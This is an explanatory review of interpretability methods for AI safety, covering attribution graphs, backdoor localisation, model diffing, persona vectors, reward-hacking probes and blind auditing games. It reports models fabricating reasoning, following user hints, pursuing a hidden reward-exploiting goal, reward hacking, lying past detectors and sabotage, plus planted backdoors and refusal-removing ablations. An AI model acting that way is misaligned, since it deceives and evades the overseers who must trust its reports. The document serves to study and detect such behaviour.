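Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false information with confidence. To study this, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had no information about that name and replied that it could not find a record of him. But when they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it answered pickleball. Pretraining rewards plausible guesses in such cases, and fine-tuning has to discourage them.

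In the graph for the first reply, features for sport promoted the names of sports, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to any conversation with the assistant activated this group directly. The model therefore seems to decline by default and to answer only when something suppresses the "can't answer" features.

In a second prompt, about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of basketball.

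The mechanism also helps to explain a naturally occurring error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active on this prompt, and when the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Haiku seems to have treated Karpathy's familiar name as a sign that it could answer this question about him.

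Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, although the proposed circuit suggests it might. The changes that did work were also large compared with the features' normal strengths. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

A model can also decline to answer a question when it knows the answer. In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic instructed Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know, but without the instruction it answered correctly. In the graph, "preschool student" activated features for young children and for role-playing as a child, and these features strengthened the "I don't know" response. Raising one feature from this circuit to three times its usual level made Haiku answer a question about its age with "I'm 5 years old!"

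Another feature in the same graph responded to hard problems. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which Haiku answered even when playing a preschooler, and strengthening the feature made a refusal more likely. The researchers presented this as a preliminary study of one graph. It is still relevant to safety tests, because a tester who sees only "I don't know" cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or isn't using it.

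### Written reasoning that does not match the computation

Many models write out a series of steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. People can use these steps to check the model only if the steps reflect how it reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Haiku.

In the first case, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps suggested. In the second case, it had to find the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. Haiku seems to have guessed the answer.

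In the third case, the prompt included the same problem, which required multiplying a cosine by 5, and a user's claim that the final answer was 4. According to the graph, Haiku divided the suggested 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Its written steps then led from 0.8 to 4, as if it had calculated the cosine first.

Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the team changed the number the user suggested, Haiku's written reasoning on the cosine problem reached whatever number the user had given, but on the square-root problem Haiku kept giving the correct answer. Changing the hint needs no access to the model's internals and is enough to show that the hint mattered. The graph also shows how the hint entered the calculation.

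The graph did not show why Haiku relied on the hint, because that probably depended on attention, which the graph holds fixed. The researchers also chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor reading thousands of ordinary responses would not have.

Tracing long responses takes a lot of computation, since each token may need its own graph. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduce the computation by tracing only a few tokens in each sentence. They first discard tokens that the model predicted with little uncertainty. They then replace each remaining token, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the meaning and the model's later predictions change. They keep the tokens with the largest effects, adjusted for uncertainty, and trace a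 small circuit from the last of them.

A neural network turns each sentence's circuit into a vector. A second vector summarises the model's activations over the sentence, as a representation of the reasoning on the page. The method then builds two graphs with one node per sentence, one from each set of vectors, and measures the distance between them:

distance = min over π of Σᵢⱼₖₗ [α(Aᵢⱼ − Bₖₗ)² + (1 − α)‖xᵢ − yₖ‖²] πᵢₖπⱼₗ

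Here xᵢ is the circuit vector for sentence i and yₖ the text vector for sentence k. A and B contain the connection strengths between sentences in the two graphs. The matrix π matches sentences in one graph to sentences in the other, and the distance is calculated with the matching that makes it smallest. The constant α sets how much the connections count compared with the sentences. Training on labelled examples lowers the distance for faithful reasoning and raises it for unfaithful reasoning. A response whose distance exceeds a threshold counts as unfaithful.

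Shen and colleagues tested this on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared it with CRV, an earlier detector that traces every token, and with a language model that judged the written reasoning against a list of criteria.

| Subject of the questions | Accuracy of the detector by Shen and colleagues | CRV, tracing every token | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | out of memory | 52.9% |
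| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 68.0% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology | 78.0% | out of memory | 70.2% |

CRV failed on two of the four sets on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Selecting which tokens to trace reduced their number by 62–69% and peak memory by 48–55%. On the two sets that CRV completed, token selection cut running time by 68% and 47%.

The detector outperformed the alternatives but was still wrong on 22–31% of responses. It was also trained on labels that people assigned using fixed criteria for unfaithful reasoning. These labels are only indirect evidence of what the model computed, so high accuracy is more direct evidence that the detector agrees with the annotators than that it identifies unfaithful reasoning. Detectors transferred fairly well between some subjects, but those trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects, or the reverse, mostly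 got less than half the usual score on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

The method also produces a different kind of evidence from the Haiku study. Its score can flag a response for review, but the neural network has compressed the circuits into vectors that a person cannot read. A reviewer would have to investigate further to find something as specific as the division of 4 by 5.

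### A model with a hidden goal

The other researchers based the hidden-goal study on a weakness in how developers train assistants. During part of training, a *reward model* scores the assistant's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model has a bias, the assistant can learn to exploit it. The researchers trained a language model on documents about a fictional study that listed such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

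The model also began to act on biases from the list that the researchers had never trained it to follow. This suggests it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of habits.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found a feature that responded to descriptions of the fictional study. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as conversations. The feature was active on all 100, whatever the subject. Without the conversation format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Five related features showed a similar pattern, though one was active in only 19% of the conversations.

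The team next examined three responses and suppressed the whole group of bias features:

- **An unwanted verse.** After writing a poem, the model often added a rhyme about having written it, one of the biases it had not practised. Suppression cut the probability of this addition from about 48% to 12%.
- **Irrelevant advice.** After listing law schools, the model told users to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 samples and to vote in 56%. These rates fell to 6% and 0%.
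- **Chocolate in soup.** When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered chocolate. Suppression changed the answer to vegetables.

In the chocolate graph, unlike the other two, the path through the bias features was weak, and stronger paths ran to "chocolate" from features for herbs and other recipe terms. Direct training on this bias had apparently given the model a habit alongside its general goal. Searching only for the goal would have missed most of the influence on that answer.

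These experiments are strong evidence that the features affected the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that tracing would uncover an unknown goal. Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for, unlike the teams in a separate blind audit of a similarly trained model. The transcoder's training data also included the documents about the fictional study, which probably made a recognisable feature easier to find. A goal that developed without any written description might be harder to recognise.

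Based on these results, Lindsey and colleagues propose searching more widely by inspecting features that are active in every conversation, since these could reflect traits the assistant acquired in training.

### From selected cases to automatic searches

Tracing gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. The Haiku cases come from that quarter, and Lindsey and colleagues describe them as "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They are less likely to include behaviour that depends mainly on attention or on features the transcoder failed to learn. The cases therefore cannot show how often Haiku's refusals or errors arise through the mechanisms traced in them.

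As a precaution, the researchers tried to choose the cases and label the features before running the interventions, so that they were not simply selecting the graphs that passed. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for tracing refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its researchers first find a direction in the activations for each behaviour and confirm on new prompts that changing it alters the behaviour. They then search for a circuit and test it on questions that they did not use in the search.

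Automation could make the choice of cases depend less on what a few experts have time to read. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that answers ordinary-language questions about a graph, such as whether a prediction relies on misleading cues. The agents follow connections between features and can strengthen or weaken features to test an explanation. A new task requires a written prompt and suitable tools, but no further training of the agents.

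Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks related to safety. In the first, it looked for irrelevant cues that influenced a probe's score. In the second, it tried to recover information that developers had fine-tuned a model to withhold, as in the word-guessing game Taboo. In the third, it looked for changes to features that would stop a model from refusing. On each task, the system performed about as well as, or better than, specialised methods that do not use attribution graphs.

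One system handled three different jobs, which is encouraging for ease of use. But where it only matched a simpler method, the graph was not necessary for the result. The tasks are also stand-ins for real audits, and each began with a definite question. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular problem may never ask the question that would reveal it. Similarly, *ADAG* applies automatic descriptions to a behaviour that earlier researchers had already identified, harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B.

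### Locating a planted backdoor

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and tried to find the parts responsible. Their method searches for a set of neurons or attention heads that controls a behaviour across many prompts, rather than drawing attribution graphs.

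The method gives each unit in the model a switch, or mask. For a unit with output u, the model uses

u′ = m · u, where m = 1 if σ(z) > 0.5 and m = 0 otherwise

Training adjusts the number z for each unit, and σ again maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Because m jumps between two values, ordinary training cannot calculate how a small change in z would affect the result. The method uses the smooth value σ(z) for that calculation but keeps the on-or-off value m when it runs the model.

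Yu and colleagues train two sets of masks together. The first is meant to leave a clean model that behaves normally with or without the trigger, and the second to leave a small circuit that produces the backdoor behaviour only when the trigger appears. An extra term in the training objective limits the size of the backdoor circuit and its overlap with the clean model.

The researchers planted each backdoor by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger. They then trained the masks on 100 examples. The results for Llama, with success rates before and after they removed the units, were as follows.

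| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Neurons removed | Success on similar data | Success on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmless request | a fixed phrase | 0.42% | 100% → 0.0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Answer a harmful request | a short string | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Misclassify a text | a poetic style | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |

After the first removal, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to 72.0%. The backdoor therefore depended on parts the model largely didn't need. The poetic trigger was harder to remove from Llama, where the backdoor still worked 30.1% of the time on a different dataset, compared with 6.6% in Qwen.

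Checking the model's general ability is essential in this kind of test. When Yu and colleagues trained the masks without the on-or-off step, the attack also stopped working, but the score on the mathematics problems fell to zero because the procedure had broken the model instead of isolating the backdoor.

They used the same approach to find units that support refusal. Removing 3.03% of Llama's attention heads and 0.79% of its neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. A separate search limited to neurons found a set of 0.32% of them whose removal had almost the same effect on refusals. More than one small set of units can therefore be essential to the same behaviour.

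The main limitation for security is that the method needs examples of the trigger to train the masks. An auditor can therefore use it to locate a backdoor that someone has already discovered, but not to determine whether an unfamiliar model contains one.

### Showing that a mechanism is present or absent

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs". If a graph shows a mechanism and changing its features has the predicted effect on the original model, there is good evidence that the mechanism contributed to that response. A few such cases are enough to show that the bias features can influence what the hidden-goal model writes, but other biased responses may involve a different mechanism, as the chocolate example shows.

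It is much harder to show that a mechanism is absent. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, for example, features for a possible final word such as "rabbit" can become active before it starts the second line. The team found these features in about half of the poems it examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned word. The graph for the cosine problem contained no sign of a calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

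*The price of knowing how a network computes* illustrates the difference between showing that a circuit is enough for a task and showing that no smaller one is, using circuits of attention heads in seven language models. The researchers register each claim in advance, then test it by intervening on newly drawn pairs of prompts. To show that three heads are enough, they need only one set of three that succeeds more than 90% of the time, but to show that no smaller set is enough, they must rule out every single head and every pair. In a model with 1,000 heads, that means 1,000 single heads and 499,500 pairs. Ruling out sets of three as well would add about 166 million.

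Even an exhaustive search of this kind covers only the chosen task and type of component, and prompts like those tested. A claim that a model has no hidden goal is much broader, because it covers every situation in which the goal might matter and every form it might take inside the model.

For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues think that finding no problem should count as only "a very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a method would find such a goal one time in four and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to

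(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

If the method would find the goal 95% of the time, the same result would reduce the chance to about 0.6%. The value of a clean result therefore depends on the detection rate. Researchers can estimate this rate by planting problems in models and counting how many an auditor finds without being told what they are.

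## What can be learned from a model's internals while it is being trained?

During training, a developer has a copy of the model from before the latest change, which an auditor of a finished model usually lacks. Anthropic compares this to updating software, where a "diff" tool shows programmers the 50 lines that changed so that they don't have to reread a million. The equivalent for neural networks is called *model diffing*, and it is mainly used to study fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than pretraining, so its effects should be limited and easier to examine than the whole model.

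### One dictionary for two models

Comparing the weights directly reveals little, since fine-tuning usually moves a great many of them slightly and a single weight has no readable meaning. A *crosscoder*, introduced in 2024, compares activations instead. It is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder rewrites their activations as

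x_base ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

x_tuned ≈ b′ + f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

The strengths f are the same in both lines, but each model has its own version of every direction. If a feature matters to only one model, training should shrink the other model's vector towards zero. The lengths of the two vectors therefore give a score for each feature:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖))

A score of 0 means that only the base model uses the feature, 0.5 means that the feature is equally important in both models, and 1 means that only the fine-tuned model uses it. For example, if d has length 0.5 and d′ has length 2, the score is ½ × (1 + 1.5/2) = 0.875, just below the usual threshold of 0.9 for calling a feature new.

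Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original crosscoder labelled many features as new when they were not. Its sparsity penalty for each feature was f(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖), which increases with the length of the feature's vectors. If a concept is weaker in the base model, training can lower the penalty by setting the base vector to zero and accepting a slightly worse reconstruction. It can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, without increasing the penalty. In both cases, a concept that the base model already had appears to come from fine-tuning.

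Minder and colleagues tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each supposedly new feature, they calculated how much of it best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β f d′ − x_base‖²

They calculated the same quantity for the chat model and divided the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Using versions of this test, they found that most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 "new" features had one of the two faults.

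A different sparsity rule largely solved the problem. It keeps only the features with the largest contributions, about 100 per token on average, and does not penalise the length of the vectors. The new features included some for false information, personal questions to the assistant, and several reasons for refusing a request.

### Finding small changes

Turning a base model into a chat assistant changes a lot. A hidden behaviour may change very little, and an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss it. Training rewards the crosscoder for accurate reconstruction, so it spends its limited number of active features on common concepts that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term that measures how well the features reconstruct the difference between the two models:

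‖(x_tuned − x_base) − Σ f(d′ − d)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of features that they reserved for differences, so the shared features cannot absorb the change. They also had each model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts and ran all the answers through both models. Fine-tuning makes the two models' answers differ even when the prompts are unrelated to it.

The team tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a particular quirk. Some models held false beliefs, and one gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. One had acquired a preference from seemingly unrelated sequences of numbers.

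For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version and strengthened or weakened them to see whether the behaviour changed. The method reliably found features that controlled the behaviour. It outperformed methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched the Activation Difference Lens. That method uses the difference in activations without a dictionary, but it needs an AI agent to probe the model. Leaving the fine-tuning data out of the crosscoder's training did not change the overall results, which matters because outside auditors may not have that data.

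Detection rates measured on narrowly fine-tuned models could be too optimistic for models that developers trained on many things at once. Narrow fine-tuning can leave a strong trace of its subject in a model's activations, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removes much of that trace.

### Comparing neuron by neuron

A crosscoder has to be trained, which took about 200 million tokens of text in Kassem and colleagues' case. Researchers can compare the neurons of a fine-tuned model and its base version one by one without this step, because both models have the same neurons in the same places. The comparison is useful only if people can interpret the neurons, and two studies from November 2026 add to the evidence that they often can.

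*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, and a tool called the J-lens translates that vector into words the model might produce. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, though its inputs alone suggest two unrelated meanings. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

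*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger open model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still had several distinct meanings.

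In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. They found that fine-tuning reuses neurons that acquired their roles during pretraining. To see whether this helps an auditor, they ran a blind test with 68 adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model. Of these, 58 gave the model a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes the test in detail.

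Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and examined each of the 58 altered models three times with each of three sets of tools. It identified the behaviour correctly in 40% of audits when it could see only the model's outputs, and in 61% when it could also push the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most. Adding the neuron readings raised this to 75%. This 14-point gain is the fairest measure of what the neuron readings contributed, because the auditor already had access to the model's internals without them.

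One model in the test would talk about Israeli food only in 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times.

In the earlier example, a clean result from an auditor with a 75% detection rate would reduce the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to about 2.7%. The real reduction could be smaller. The 75% comes only from tests on altered models, so it does not show how often the auditor would raise a false alarm on a clean one. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers. Finally, a goal that emerged by accident might look quite different from a behaviour that someone trained on purpose.

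Shone and Dunlap also studied *unlearning*, which is fine-tuning meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they examined appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元, 14 of 23 models still gave the highest probability to the right answer on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. Hiding knowledge may still block ordinary requests, but it is a weaker safeguard than removal. Developers normally check unlearning with a test, but they can't tell from a low score alone whether the knowledge was removed or hidden.

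### Persona vectors

Model diffing looks for changes of any kind. If a developer is worried about a particular trait, such as flattery or malice, a simpler tool is a *persona vector*, a direction in the residual stream that represents the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. They prompt the model to show the trait in one set of responses and to suppress it in another, record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract the averages:

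v = mean(x when showing the trait) − mean(x when suppressing it)

Suppose, with made-up numbers in two dimensions, that the average activation is (3, 1) for flattering responses and (1, 1) for plain ones. The persona vector is then (2, 0), so only the first dimension distinguishes them. To measure flattery in a new response, researchers project its activation x onto this direction:

score = x · v / ‖v‖

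An activation of (2.5, 4) has a score of 2.5. Researchers can also add a multiple of v to the activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract one to weaken it. This steering works best in the middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual in a language model.

The same score can screen training data before anyone trains on it. Some prompts produce a high score whatever the answer, such as a request to write dialogue for a villain, so the useful quantity is a difference. Researchers run the model on each training response y and on the answer y′ that the model itself gives to the same prompt, then average the gap over all n examples:

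expected shift = (1/n) Σ (x(y) − x(y′)) · v / ‖v‖

If the training responses score 2.4 on average and the model's own answers score 1.1, the data is likely to push the model towards the trait. Researchers can also rank individual examples by the gap between the two scores and inspect or remove those with the largest gaps. *Where is the Mind?* describes how researchers have used persona vectors to predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

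That paper offers an explanation for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, can start to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Shifting the whole model along an "evil" direction apparently reduces the training error faster than learning only to write insecure code. A dataset can therefore change a model's character even if it contains no openly malicious text, and a person who reads the examples may see only bad code.

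Developers often train a new model on the responses of an older one, a process called *distillation*. *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes earlier work in which traits such as negative emotion and political censorship passed to the new model even after researchers had removed the documents that displayed them. The signal can be spread so thinly over the whole dataset that no single example looks suspicious. The post's own method could identify a planted trait in such data without anyone specifying the trait in advance, which a persona vector requires.

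Other work traces unwanted behaviour to the individual training examples that caused it. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and their training data, reported in September 2026 that the interpretability company Goodfire had done this with Ai2's open training pipeline. Goodfire also predicted how training on people's preferences would change the model's behaviour, and tested targeted fixes that kept the general improvements. Outsiders can do this only because the whole pipeline is public.

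To be useful throughout training, a persona vector must also keep its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that this is possible, using vectors for four traits extracted from copies of Ai2's OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining. Vectors from early copies could still steer the finished assistant, so the directions had survived every later stage of training. The paper concludes that later training mostly adjusts how strongly a trait appears, and that most of the suppression happens in the stage when the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

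*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to audit two open models, but it leaves open whether the results would survive fine-tuning or apply to other models. It also found that traits are not independent. Some pairs interfered when the researchers combined their vectors, while traits that the model already showed by default stayed stable. In some cases the standard procedure failed to produce a vector for a trait, but a vector from a related fine-tuned model worked, so failure to extract a vector is weak evidence that the trait is absent.

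### Detecting reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an automatic check often determines the reward for an attempt at a task. These checks are rarely perfect, like the biased reward models in the hidden-goal study. A model asked to write a program may get full reward by exploiting a bug in the tests, and training then reinforces the exploit. This is called *reward hacking*, and developers want to catch it early because it may lead to broader misbehaviour.

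In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire reports that three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) engaged in reward hacking in 50–96% of their attempts on three benchmarks for AI agents. The examples range from copying a memorised solution, against instructions, to recognising an evaluation and reasoning about its hidden tests. Some are much milder than others, so the figures do not show that the models sabotaged most of their tasks.

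Goodfire built its probes the same way persona vectors are built, by taking the difference between average activations, in this case on simple synthetic code examples. It then used the resulting direction to score real attempts. To check what the direction represents, the team searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activate it most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a system for turning aerial photographs into maps, which cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither passage is a coding exercise, so the direction seems to represent something more general than a coding style, though the passages do not show that the direction causes the hacking.

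Goodfire compared the probes with monitors, which are separate language models that read the written reasoning and judge whether an attempt is a hack. It found that the probes caught hacks the monitors missed and generalised well beyond their training data. But 50–96% of the attempts in these benchmarks are hacks, so a monitor that flagged every attempt would be right that often. A good probe must also avoid flagging honest attempts.

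Probes also take much less compute to run. Goodfire cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each transcript had 2,000 tokens, a language model would have to read almost a trillion tokens, whereas a probe reuses activations from the original run.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If this continues, monitors that read text will miss more, and the case for reading activations will strengthen.

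Goodfire's hacking rates come from released models, and the company was still researching how best to use the probes in training. Two other projects come closer to studying models during training, in different ways. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on examples of hacking with a control version. While the model is still writing a response, sparse autoencoders convert its activations at several layers into features, and a classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the response is a hack. The hacks are artificial, however, because the researchers taught them to the model directly.

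*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning and looks for signs that precede reward hacking. The researchers give every saved copy of the model the same tasks and proposed solutions to assess. They use probes to check the activations for three things: a judgement of whether the solution is correct, a prediction of whether it will earn the reward, and reasoning about how to exploit the gap between the two. Because the solutions never change, a change in the probes' scores must come from the model rather than from later copies writing different things. The probes are trained on labels taken from the model's answers to direct questions, so any errors in those answers carry over to the probes.

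### Training against the signal

Once a probe can detect cheating, a developer could include its score in the reward. If R is the reward for the task, s the probe's score and λ a constant, the new reward would be

R′ = R − λs

Training would then favour attempts that solve the task without activating the probe. The probe's score would probably fall, either because the model had stopped cheating or because it was still cheating in ways the probe no longer detects. The developer couldn't tell which from the score alone, and in the second case would also have lost a working way to detect cheating.

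A good argument for using the probe's signal anyway is that without it, the developer keeps rewarding every hack that passes the check, even those the probe has found. If the probe is accurate enough, honest work should become the easier way to earn a high reward.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) tested this argument with a detector that reads a model's activations for signs of lying. If the detector flagged a response, a careful and expensive reviewer examined it and strongly preferred the truth. If it missed a lie, the training data marked the lie as the better response, as if a cheaper reviewer had believed it. Whether the model became honest depended mainly on the share of lies the detector caught and the training method.

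As the detector caught fewer lies, the tendency to lie rose sharply with GRPO, where the model keeps generating new responses during training. It rose only somewhat, and stayed far lower, with DPO, which uses a fixed set of response pairs. This is probably because a model that generates new responses has more chances to produce lies that the detector misses, which training then reinforces.

A simplified calculation shows why the detection rate matters so much. Suppose an honest response earns 0, an undetected lie +1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share p of the lies, the average reward for lying is

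(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

At p = 0.91 this is −0.82, and at p = 0.68 it is −0.36, so honesty earns a higher reward in both cases. Below p = 0.5, lying earns more. However, developers measure p, the share of lies the detector catches, on lies the model tells before training. If training shifts the model towards lies that the detector catches less often, p falls, and training with a detector that looked safe at the start can end up rewarding dishonesty.

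Those two values of p come from the study. The detector caught about 68% of lies when set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 honest responses, and about 91% when set to allow one per 100. A developer can therefore make training safer by accepting more false alarms and paying for more reviews, at least while the detector remains accurate.

Training on an internal signal can improve the measurement without changing what it was supposed to measure. The unlearning results are a warning of this risk, although the training there targeted the model's output. Similarly, later training of OLMo-3-7B suppressed traits while their persona vectors remained usable.

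Some uses of a probe put less optimization pressure on it. Goodfire suggests pausing a run when a hack is in progress, or using the probe to find broken tests and impossible tasks and fixing them before training continues. Repairing a test removes the reward for every hack that relied on the fault, including those the probe missed. Discarding flagged attempts is risky because the hacks that remain in the training data are the ones the probe missed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring and discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do.

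A developer who trains against a probe needs a separate check that isn't part of the reward, such as comparing neurons before and after training or having people review a random sample of attempts. The check becomes less independent if the developer repeatedly uses it to decide which training runs to keep, because that selects for models that pass it.

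## What do they add to audits before release and to investigations afterwards?

Auditors have more time before release than a runtime check allows, but they often have no particular suspicion to test. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise that tested whether people could uncover a problem under those conditions.

### The auditing game

Researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden objective described earlier, which was to exploit the biases of reward models. The fictional study listed 52 of these biases, including some harmful ones, such as a reluctance to tell users to see a doctor. The researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the 52. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained.

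Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams had both white-box access and the training data, which contained the documents about the fictional study, so their success is not clear evidence for white-box access alone. Later tests with AI agents as auditors helped to separate the two advantages. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text that left those documents out. The autoencoder may have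 helped partly by letting the agents search for incriminating documents.

Four teams are also too few to estimate a detection rate, and researchers have since built more test cases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models with behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, that they do not disclose when asked. Anthropic has also run a blind game with three models that it trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. They misbehave when Anthropic's staff use them but generally not elsewhere. The researchers did not train them to evade audits, so they are easier to detect than a model that hides its sabotage.

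### Turning an activation into text

A sparse autoencoder gives auditors a list of features that someone still has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool to describe an activation in ordinary language, without a preset list of concepts. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

One of them, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation. Researchers give it a fixed prompt that asks for the description, and insert the activation in place of one prompt token's vector. The other model, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. It is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, followed by a linear map.

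If x is the activation, scaled to length 1, and x̂ is the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because researchers cannot directly calculate how a small change in its weights would affect the error through its choice of words. Descriptions that lead to a lower error receive a higher reward.

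Without further training, a copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The team therefore began by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. Claude had been asked to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbaliser thus started from another model's guesses, and the team acknowledges that this adds unknown biases.

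To measure the quality of the reconstruction, the researchers compare its error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of the average guess)

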